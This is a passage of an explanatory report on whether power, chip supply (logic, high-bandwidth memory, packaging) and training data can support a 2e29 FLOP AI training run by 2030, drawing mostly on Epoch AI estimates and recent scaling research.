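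Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, so only a quarter of the proposed power will go into use. This is a good reason to distrust announcements, but it applies less to the sites in the table, which are already under construction. A site can also stay in the total after a developer withdraws. At Abilene, OpenAI uses the original data center, but Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the owner and user of an adjacent expansion due in late 2027.

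The opposing view is that developers can get around the grid, since they have other ways to get electricity and can afford them. *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 essay by four Epoch AI researchers, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think".

Developers can build a power plant on the site, which avoids both the transmission line and the wait for a grid connection. Gas and solar plants can be completed in under two years. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year, so adding 6 GW over several years would not be unusual. Many developers seem to be choosing on-site power. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that the largest data centers proposed in the first half of the year would generate all their power off the grid.

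The head of NextEra has warned that new pipelines to supply gas plants could be hard to build. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The rise of AI*, AI could require American gas production to rise by 10 to 20 percent, while new export terminals need about as much again. The think tank believes this is technically feasible and that regulation is the main obstacle. Building many new gas plants would also be hard to reconcile with pledges by Google, Microsoft and Amazon to become carbon neutral by 2030. Solar power would avoid the need for pipelines, but a data center that relied on it would need batteries or another source at night.

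A developer can also agree to use less electricity when the grid is short of it. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, and much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. American power plants could generate about 1,200 GW in 2024, while average output in 2023 was 477 GW. Not all of the difference is available, since solar panels and wind turbines cannot run on demand. But a data center that could switch to batteries or pause its work during a shortage would need less new generating capacity. Pausing for 100 hours a year would lengthen a training run by about 1 percent. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI companies should accept such interruptions because getting power sooner is worth more to them than perfect reliability.

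Developers can save time by using generators to make up for missing grid supply. xAI did this at Colossus 1, which went from 35 MW of IT power in August 2024 to 278 MW the following February. New Carlisle went from 398 to 1,037 MW in less than a year and a half. Slow grids may have delayed other projects, but through 2026 the largest sites still grew fast enough for the 2030 target. ERCOT and PJM forecast shortages from the combined demand of everyone on their grids, whereas one 6 GW run would need only about 0.5 percent of US generating capacity.

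### What power costs next to chips

In 2024, Epoch AI compared the cost of power with the cost of chips. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts of capacity. Building a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or an estimated $2,500 with carbon capture, which adds between $1,500 and $4,000 per chip. Electricity from the plant adds about $2,000, even at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost twice what data centers usually pay. With carbon capture, power comes to $6,000 per chip, or 20 percent of the chip's price.

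Epoch AI expected power to cost 40 percent as much as chips by 2030, twice the earlier share. It assumed that computing power per dollar would grow eightfold in six years while computing power per watt would grow only fourfold, so a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power.

More recent growth rates give a lower figure. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, which would be about sixfold in six years. If computing power per watt grows by 40 percent a year, it will grow 7.5-fold over the same period. A dollar's worth of chips would then draw about a fifth less power than in 2024, and power would cost about 16 percent as much as the chips. At the slower efficiency growth of 28 percent a year, power would cost 28 percent as much as the chips. Even if high demand doubled the price of building the plant, power would cost between 27 and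 46 percent as much. A developer that can afford the chips for such a run can probably afford the power.

Waiting for cheaper power could cost more than building an expensive plant. When the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, a chip loses about a quarter of its value each year. A $30,000 chip kept in storage for a year would lose almost $8,000 in value, more than the $6,000 for its power in the expensive case. This explains why developers accept costly generators and temporary arrangements that other industries would avoid.

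But the calculation assumes that developers can buy as much generating equipment as they want at roughly today's price. Epoch AI considered this plausible up to about 100 GW, but thought expanding further would take an unprecedented effort. It was less sure how quickly money could overcome political resistance or transformer shortages, so it kept its estimate of supply within existing forecasts. A developer that pays more for a transformer may get it sooner, but another customer then waits longer. The richest developer might still get 6 GW for one run, but these delays could prevent several developers from doing so in the same year.

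## Chips: processors, packaging and memory

A developer with 6 GW of power still needs the chips to use it. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP requires about 16 million H100-equivalents, and manufacturers had sold only about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. How fast sales can grow depends on three components that very few companies know how to make.

### How an AI chip is made

The processor, or logic, does the computing. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits on 12-inch silicon disks called wafers, then cuts each wafer into dozens of rectangular dies. For AI chips, it uses its newest manufacturing processes, which have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for this "leading-edge"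 logic. It relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest features.

The processor also needs fast memory close by, because it can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this with stacks of memory chips right next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it.

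Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one chip. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon full of wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on these components, TSMC typically finishes the logic dies about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before. The memory has to arrive before packaging starts, and a packaging failure can ruin both the logic die and the attached memory.

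Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that none of the three components can replace another, so the one in shortest supply limits output. If TSMC makes enough logic dies for 3 million chips but the memory companies deliver enough memory for only 1 million, the industry can finish 1 million, and the remaining dies go into storage. Designers could stretch scarce memory by putting less in each chip, but they have been adding more. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

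### The 2024 projection

Epoch AI's 2024 study uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents for two different quantities. The first is the world production needed for one developer to do a training run of 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI rounds the number of chips needed for that run to almost 20 million, so if a developer can get at most a fifth of the world's production, the world has to make about 100 million. The second is Epoch AI's estimate of how many could be available to a single run. If those are 26 percent of the world's stock, the share used in the study, the total stock would be nearly 400 million, about four times the number needed for the 2e29 FLOP run.

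Epoch AI first estimated how fast chip production could grow. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to increase by 50 percent a year for five years. Because TSMC was also raising its prices, Epoch AI took this to mean about 35 percent more chips each year. AMD's forecast for its market implied growth of about 60 percent a year. TSMC's packaging capacity had recently been growing by 30 to 100 percent a year, and forecasts for HBM growth ranged from 45 to 60 percent. Epoch AI settled on growth of 30 to 100 percent a year in the number of dies. Computing power would grow faster than that, since each generation of chips does more computation with the same area of silicon.

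Epoch AI also checked that there would be enough logic wafers. In early 2024 the world made between 100,000 and 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, and Epoch AI expected this to grow by 5 to 20 percent a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. It assigned about 20 percent of these to AI chips. The chips made from that share could together perform between 2e30 and 4e31 FLOP a year.

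Only part of this is available to one run. We can roughly reproduce the study's central result by taking the middle of each range, meaning the value that is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. For the world's stock, this is about 9e30 FLOP a year. For the length of the run, which the study puts at two to nine months, it is 4.2 months. With 26 percent of the chips, one run would have

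9e30 × 0.26 × 4.2 / 12 ≈ 8e29 FLOP

The study's own median estimate is 9e29 FLOP, four and a half times the target of 2e29. Its estimates range from 1e29 FLOP (20 million H100-equivalents) to 5e30 FLOP (400 million). The low end is only half the target, so even in 2024 the supply of chips was likely, but not certain, to be sufficient.

Epoch AI also considered an upper case, in which TSMC uses its entire capacity at 5 nm and below for AI chips from 2024 until 2030. The largest run would then be between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP. AI's share of the wafers would rise fivefold, from 20 percent to all of them, and five times the median of 9e29 is 4.5e30, the geometric middle of this range. The case is unrealistic because it leaves no leading-edge wafers for phones or computers and assumes that packaging and memory keep up. It is useful mainly for showing that existing plans for wafer production could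 support a run well above the target.

Production has so far exceeded most of the forecasts used in the study. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that it sold about 2.7 million, including the H200, a version of the same chip with more memory. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for leading-edge logic add up to 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of about 53 percent, while the study had expected no more than 20 percent. These figures may somewhat overstate the growth, because Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer and so counts any price rise as extra wafers. For the 3 nm process, another analyst firm, SemiAnalysis, counts 4 to 12 percent fewer wafers than Epoch AI in each quarter of 2025. Even so, price rises alone would not easily explain growth so far above the forecast.

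### Which component ran short

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of its supply of leading-edge logic.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI took the number of chips of each type that designers had sold, added those that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and multiplied by the amount of silicon, memory and packaging in each chip. It estimated supply differently for each component. It calculated the number of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relied on analysts' reports. It also shifted each supply figure back by several weeks to match when factories were making parts for the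 chips sold in 2025. For prices, defect rates and other uncertain inputs, it drew values at random from plausible ranges, repeated the calculation many times and reported the median.

Many of these inputs are guesses about private contracts, and the estimate leaves out parts that Google and Amazon may have had in storage. But the gap between 12 and 90 percent is too large for any likely error to close.

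| Component | Main makers | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC | about 12% | 14% | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90% | 19% | 15% |

A 90 percent share does not by itself prove a shortage. AI chip makers are almost the only buyers of HBM and this kind of packaging, so they would take most of the supply even if it were plentiful. Quarterly changes in the shares and suppliers' statements about their order books are better evidence, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) uses both to date the shortages.

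Packaging was the scarcest component in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to roughly 80 to 85 percent.

Memory became the main constraint during 2025. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter, partly because new American export controls had closed off most of the Chinese market. China had been a major buyer, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, shortly before the controls. Losing those sales briefly left more memory for other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide HBM sales fell from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia and Google then increased production of chips with much more memory, and in the second half of the year the four designers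 used nearly all the HBM in the world.

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component cost rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. This rise is probably real. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges for the two quarters are 48 to 56 percent and 60 to 67 percent, which do not overlap. They do overlap if the cost estimates for all components are wrong at once in the least favorable way, but that is unlikely. The rise reflects the larger amount of memory in each chip as well as the shortage.

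### Why logic is a softer limit, and for how long

To double their output before new factories are built, AI chip designers would need another 12 percent of leading-edge logic capacity, on top of the 12 percent they already use. TSMC's other customers, who make phones, computers and networking equipment, would have to give up about one wafer in seven. Packaging capacity is too limited to double output this way. If AI chips already use 90 percent of it, taking the rest would increase output by only 11 percent.

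AI designers can also afford to outbid other customers. Logic makes up about 13 percent of what they pay for components, so paying twice as much for wafers would raise their component costs by only about 13 percent. A phone maker with thinner profits would find it harder to match the price. One customer has taken most of a new process before. Apple used about 90 percent of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023, as Epoch AI notes.

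High-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls between logic and packaging in how easily its supply can expand. Existing HBM production lines were full in late 2025, but the same companies make ordinary memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and they can convert some of those factories to HBM. Much of the growth in HBM production in 2024 came from such conversions. In 2025, demand for AI chips drove up memory prices in all of these industries.

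Logic may soon become a harder limit because AI chips are moving to 3 nm. Most of those sold in 2025 used processes of the 5 nm family, but Google's newest TPU and AMD's MI350 already use 3 nm, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will too. The four designers used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, which is 12 percent of the 3.2 to 3.5 million that Epoch AI counts for the period. The supply of 3 nm wafers is smaller, at a rate of about 1.8 million a year in the last quarter of 2025. If all the designers' wafers had been 3 nm, they would have used 23 percent of that supply. If their demand then doubled twice, they would need about 90 percent of it, which would put logic in the same position as packaging in 2024.

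The move to 3 nm chips could delay a bottleneck in leading-edge logic. A 3 nm wafer provides more computing power than a 5 nm wafer, so designers need fewer wafers for the same number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm production also grew from 80,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 445,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But much of that increase came from starting up a new process, and TSMC cannot repeat it without building more factories. Epoch AI expects leading-edge logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

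### The state of supply in late 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia brought out the H100 in large numbers. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

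The supply of computing power grows because factories make more chips and because newer chips are faster. Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because newer models made up a larger share of the shipment.

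Demand has grown faster still. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, Epoch AI reports, although a dollar usually buys more computing power each year. Memory remains the scarcest component. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. As of May 2026, all three suppliers had sold nearly everything they could make, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage was expected to last through 2027.

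If that forecast is right, the shortage will slow the growth of the world's chip stock for another year but will end well before a 2030 training run would start. But such forecasts depend on demand as much as on new factories. In 2024, buyers had reserved most HBM production until 2026, and the shortage was worse in 2026.

Expansion plans are clearest for packaging. The table shows analysts' estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, compiled by Epoch AI. Growth rates are calculated between the midpoints of successive ranges.

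| End of year | Packaging capacity (wafers a month) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 43% |

TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity much more than it planned. In 2024 it intended to grow capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026, which would have given it about 59,000 wafers a month by now. But the growth rate has fallen by almost half each year, and the rate for 2026 is in the lower part of the 30 to 100 percent range that the 2024 study assumed. TSMC may be adding less because packaging is no longer the scarcest component. If instead it cannot add more, packaging could become the bottleneck again once memory is easier to get.

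TSMC is also investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix to expand its memory production, including new lines and the ASML machines to equip them.

The offer makes sense because the two sides face different risks. A chip buyer loses revenue every month that it lacks memory, while a memory company risks building too much capacity. A new factory takes years to build and many more to earn back its cost, so a company that expands during a boom may finish just as demand falls, and then have to sell at low prices or leave the factory idle. The risk is real because spending on AI already consumes most of the operating profit of the largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026. Customers who pay for the production lines in advance take over part of the risk.

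The same caution may explain why demand has so often surprised suppliers. In 2024 TSMC forecast that demand would grow 50 percent a year for five years, but in 2025 the four designers more than doubled their spending on components. A manufacturer that plans for 50 percent growth and gets over 100 percent will run short even if it completes every factory on time.

### Does current growth reach the target?

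About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The total tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were sold that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, manufacturers would sell 33 million in 2026, 83 million in 2027, 208 million in 2028 and 521 million in 2029. The total sold would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026 and 870 million by the end of 2029.

The first step of this projection looks about right. It implies that the stock grows 2.7-fold in 2026, close to the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year that Epoch AI reported in November. The stock grows slightly faster than annual sales at first because sales in earlier years were so small.

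On this path, the world would pass 100 million, the number judged necessary in the 2024 study, during 2027. It would reach nearly 400 million, the stock underlying the study's median projection, in early 2029.

A six-month run that finishes at the end of 2030 has to start in the middle of the year. New chips take roughly three to six months to go from sale to operation, so the run could use chips sold by about the end of 2029. The next table shows how large the stock of chips would be by then at different growth rates, and what share of it a run with 16 million H100-equivalents would take. The last column compares that share with the 5 to 7.5 percent of the world's operating capacity that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025.

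| Growth in annual sales after 2025 | World stock, end of 2029 (million H100-equivalents) | Share needed for the run | Part of an OpenAI-sized research capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 870 | 1.8% | 25–37% |
| 1.9-fold a year | 360 | 4.5% | 60–90% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 180 | 9% | more than all of it |
| No growth | 73 | 22% | more than all of it |

At the current rate of growth, a developer with OpenAI's 2025 share of the world's chips would need only about a third of its research chips for the run. If chip sales stayed at their 2025 level, the run would take 22 percent of the world's stock. That is less than the 26 percent in the 2024 study, but far more than the share any developer has for research today.

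The calculation's starting figure of 20 million is uncertain, because most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that error would move the dates by only five months. The count compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and some chips fall further short of their peak than others. It also includes chips that no longer work. This hardly matters if sales grow quickly, since most of the stock would then be less than two years old, but without growth more than a quarter of the stock would date from 2025 or earlier. The count also covers chips in every country, including Chinese ones that an American developer would not use.

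The most doubtful assumption is that growth of 2.5-fold a year can last until 2029. At 450 watts each, the efficiency Meta plans for Hyperion, 870 million H100-equivalents would draw about 390 GW, while forecasts of AI power capacity in 2030 are closer to 100 GW. Customers would probably stop buying chips at this rate well before 2029 because they would not have enough power to run them.

Packaging also suggests slower growth. In 2025 TSMC could package about twice as many wafers as in 2024, while the computing power of new chips grew 2.7-fold, so each packaging wafer yielded about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. If that improvement continues and packaging capacity grows by 43 percent a year, as expected for 2026, the computing power of new chips will grow about 1.9-fold each year (1.43 × 1.3). Growth may be faster with Rubin, since a new generation usually brings a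 larger improvement than an average year.

If chip sales grew 1.9-fold a year, there would still be enough chips for a run of 2e29 FLOP. But a developer with OpenAI's 2025 share of the world's chips would have to put 60 to 90 percent of its research chips into that run for six months. To keep half of them for other research, it would need either a larger share or sales growth of 2.0- to 2.3-fold a year.

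## Data: how much there is to learn from

Even with enough power and chips for a run of 2e29 FLOP, a developer would need about 820 trillion tokens of training data, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The largest known datasets of 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens of public text and code.

### How far text goes

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, contains about 500 trillion tokens, not counting duplicates. That is 33 times as many as the largest datasets of 2024, which had about 15 trillion. At the usual ratio of data to model size, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 7.5e28 FLOP. That is about 1,100 times the compute that 15 trillion tokens would support, because the model grows along with the data.

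The text on the web in 2024 would therefore support little more than a third of the target. But Epoch AI expects the stock of text to grow about 7 percent a year, or 50 percent by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens. That would support 1.7e29 FLOP, just short of the target. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate of only 3 percent a year, at which the stock in 2030 would support 1.1e29 FLOP.

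A shortage of data also limits a run less strictly than a shortage of chips does. With 2e29 FLOP and only 500 trillion tokens, a developer could still train a model, using 67 trillion parameters instead of 41 trillion and 7.5 tokens per parameter, though it would be somewhat worse than one trained on enough data. Using the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that a developer could undertrain a model by a factor of up to 3,000 before extra compute reduced the loss only a tenth as fast as in a balanced run.

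The figure of 500 trillion tokens is uncertain. Existing collections, such as the public web archive Common Crawl, contain perhaps 100 trillion tokens, enough for 3e27 FLOP. Including private data could raise the total to 3,000 trillion, enough for 2.7e30 FLOP. The 500 trillion figure also relies on two adjustments that cancel out. Epoch AI assumes that developers discard four-fifths of the text as low quality and train on the remaining 100 trillion tokens five times.

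Copyright could make some text unavailable for training. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect on the total, because individual authors rarely sue and large publishers can sell licenses, as The Atlantic and Stack Overflow have done with OpenAI. Restrictions would mostly affect books and newspapers, which are among the best sources.

Developers are using up the web's text quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the datasets for leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online essay, notes that Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. If datasets keep growing 2.7-fold a year from there, they will reach 500 trillion tokens around the end of 2027. The 2024 study put this about two years later, because fourfold annual growth in compute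 requires data only to double each year.

### Images, video and audio

Epoch AI estimates that the internet contains roughly 10 trillion images, based on people taking about a trillion photos a year. It also estimates that there are 10 trillion seconds of video, based mainly on YouTube's roughly 14 billion videos, which average ten minutes each.

To compare this material with text, Epoch AI converts it into text tokens. Image models also work with tokens, each chosen from a fixed list. One efficient system represents an image with 32 tokens from a list of 2,048. Choosing one item from such a list conveys 11 bits of information, while a typical text token conveys 16, so the image is equivalent to

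32 × 11 / 16 = 22 text tokens

Epoch AI uses the same figure for a second of video. It considers anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible. The low figure comes from an experiment in which a 32-by-32-pixel picture added about as much information to a written description as two or three more words. The high figure comes from a less compact system that uses 256 tokens per image and a much longer list. Some models use more, such as Meta's Chameleon, which uses 1,024 tokens per image.

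The table shows how the choice affects the largest run, at 20 tokens per parameter and with the stocks of 2024.

| Data | Trillion tokens | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 500 | 7.5e28 |
| With images and video at 2 tokens each | 540 | 8.7e28 |
| With images and video at 22 tokens each | 940 | 2.7e29 |
| With images and video at 290 tokens each | 6,300 | 1.2e31 |

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need each image and each second of video to be worth about 16 text tokens. If the amounts of text, images and video all grow by half before 2030, two or three tokens each would be enough. According to the 2024 study, images and video would permit a run ten times larger than text alone, but for that each would have to add as many tokens as text does. The study's estimate of 400 trillion tokens for images and video together would allow a run only a little over three times larger.

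Audio adds less. Epoch AI estimates that the internet has between 500 billion and 1 trillion seconds of audio, not counting what duplicates video or existing transcripts. Well-compressed audio takes up to 1,500 bits per second, equivalent to almost 100 text tokens, so the total is 50 to 100 trillion tokens. Most of this information describes how the recording sounds. A second of speech contains only about three tokens of words, so transcripts of all this audio would come to 3 trillion tokens at most.

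That points to a weakness in all of these conversions. They measure how much information a recording contains, while developers care about how much a model improves by training on it. Epoch AI cites a study in which models trained on both speech and text did better than models trained on either alone, but Epoch found too little research to conclude that images and video improve language skills. Epoch's *AI in 2030* adds that models score below human level on visual questions that are simpler than the text questions they can handle. Epoch expects developers to use much more image and video data in the near term but is unsure whether they will continue after that.

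A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* relays a more basic doubt from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The next text token is one of about 65,000 possibilities, whereas the next video frame could differ in vastly more ways, most of them irrelevant. A model that has to predict every pixel may spend most of its training compute on details that teach it little. Images and video therefore contain enough tokens to cover the shortfall in text, but we do not know whether models would learn as much from them, particularly about reasoning.

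### Training on the same data again

Developers can also make several passes over the same data, called epochs. In the best-known experiments, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for one pass over 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size for four passes over a quarter of those tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

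They summarized their results in a formula for the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as the repeated data:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of passes after the first. Five passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over about 4.5 times as much unique data, and further passes can't raise that multiple above 16. Epoch AI's estimate starts from 100 trillion good tokens. By this formula, five passes over them would be equivalent to 450 trillion unique tokens, close to the 500 trillion that Epoch AI assumes.

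Newer experiments found a lower value for repeated data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each run with one pass over the same data and with an equally long run on fresh data. Each token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. But at about 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth only half a fresh one after four to five passes. At that rate, five passes over 100 trillion tokens would be worth about 300 trillion fresh tokens, enough for a training run of only 2.7e28 FLOP.

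They also found a simple measure of what repetition costs. Compared with training on fresh data, the loss rises almost in proportion to

z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes through the data fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed close to 4. This difference explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. If the second result, from models with at most 2 billion parameters, holds for one with 41 trillion, a developer who increases parameters and data together should be able to repeat data about as often as today.

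Models trained on more tokens per parameter seem to tolerate more repetition. At 300 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens kept half their value until about the tenth pass. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) infers the opposite trend from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong reply that small errors in such a formula cause large errors in the estimated value of a token. They calculate their own estimates directly from measured losses.

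Their runs omitted weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters toward zero during training and makes a network less likely to memorize its data. Kim and colleagues show how much this can matter when data is limited to 200 million tokens and compute is unlimited. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models did consistently better. The largest made eight passes over the data, which took about 1,100 times the compute that the 20-token rule would assign to 200 million tokens.

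The benefit of this extra compute is limited, however. In Kim and colleagues' fit, even an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, only about 0.04 lower than the model with 1.4 billion parameters. They beat that projected limit by independently training three models with 300 million parameters each and averaging their predictions. They estimate that using both larger models and more of them would match the standard method with 5.17 times less data, and they expect this advantage to persist with larger datasets. If even half of it did, 500 trillion tokens would be more than enough for the target, though the developer would need more compute to make up for the missing data.

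Repetition also affects how strictly developers should filter. One widely used web dataset keeps only 2.4 percent of the raw text, although some of what it removes is duplicates that Epoch AI has already excluded. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over the strictly filtered version. A milder filter with fewer passes would probably do better than either, so as good data becomes scarce, developers can recover some of the text they now discard.

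### Why the range is so wide

Epoch AI estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of all types of human-made data by 2030. This puts the data ceiling on training compute at 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The high estimate for data is about 50 times the low one, but the high estimate for the ceiling is about 3,000 times the low one because compute rises with the square of the data.

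Epoch AI gives an example of how the high end could be reached. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video, each counted as 100 tokens, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. If this stock doubles by 2030, and developers discard 80 percent of it and train on the rest ten times, they would have the equivalent of about 20 quadrillion tokens.

The 40 trillion is four times the central estimate for images or for video alone, and twice the estimate for both together. The ten passes are the most doubtful step, because the calculation treats repeated data as if it were fresh. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes are worth 7.8 passes over fresh data, which lowers the top of the range by 40 percent. Under Chai and Xiong's measurements at 20 tokens per parameter, they are worth less than 5.5, which lowers it by more than two-thirds.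 Even so, the top of the range stays far above the target of 2e29 FLOP. The target lies near the bottom of the range, where images and video add little and developers have to discard much of the text.

### Sparse models need more text

All these figures assume 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio measured on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many leading models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained such models with different degrees of sparsity, the share of experts that stay inactive. For a given compute budget, the best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active parameters. Each token takes less compute, so the same budget allows training on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same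 pattern at five compute budgets.

*Slowdown After 2028* calls the consequence the "MoE data wall". Using results from Abnar and colleagues, it concludes that a model with one in eight parameters active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one with one in 32 active needs about six times as many. It multiplies the ratio Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B, 40 tokens per parameter, by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparser model.

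| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP (trillions) | Largest run with 500 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense) | 820 | 7.5e28 |
| 60 (one in 8 active) | 1,400 | 2.5e28 |
| 120 (one in 32 active, or one in 8 from Meta's ratio) | 2,000 | 1.3e28 |
| 240 (one in 32 active, from Meta's ratio) | 2,800 | 6.3e27 |

At 240 tokens per active parameter, the web's text would support only a thirtieth of the target. Epoch AI mentions in a note that sparsity could lower the data ceiling by a factor of ten or more, but leaves this effect out because the scaling of sparse models was poorly understood.

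Repeating data is a less reliable way to make up for a shortage when models are sparse. Jha and colleagues trained dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. Eight passes over the data did little harm to the smallest dense models, while repetition began to harm sparse ones at four. Sparse models still outperformed dense ones up to 16 passes, but did worse at 32. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, because inactive parameters also give a network room to memorize. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, kept sparse models ahead even beyond 64 passes, but nothing fully replaced fresh data.

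*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse training makes repeated data useful for longer, which seems to contradict this. But with a fixed amount of data, it finds the lowest loss when only about half of the parameters are inactive, far fewer than in the designs behind the objection. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) likewise finds that denser models preserve reasoning better when data is limited.

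Developers chose very sparse models because compute was scarcer than text. If text becomes scarcer, they can make their models denser and accept a smaller gain from each FLOP. The objection therefore weakens the case for a 2e29 FLOP run with today's designs, but a denser model could still use that much compute. The multipliers of three and six are also uncertain because they come from runs many orders of magnitude smaller.

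### Synthetic data

A model can also produce training data for its successor. This can work mainly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A developer can have a model write a hundred programs for the same task, run a test on each and keep only those that pass. The programs that remain are better than the model's average output, so a new model can learn something from them. The same approach works for mathematics problems with known answers. For essays or research papers, the developer has to use another model to judge the output, and that model's errors get into the data.

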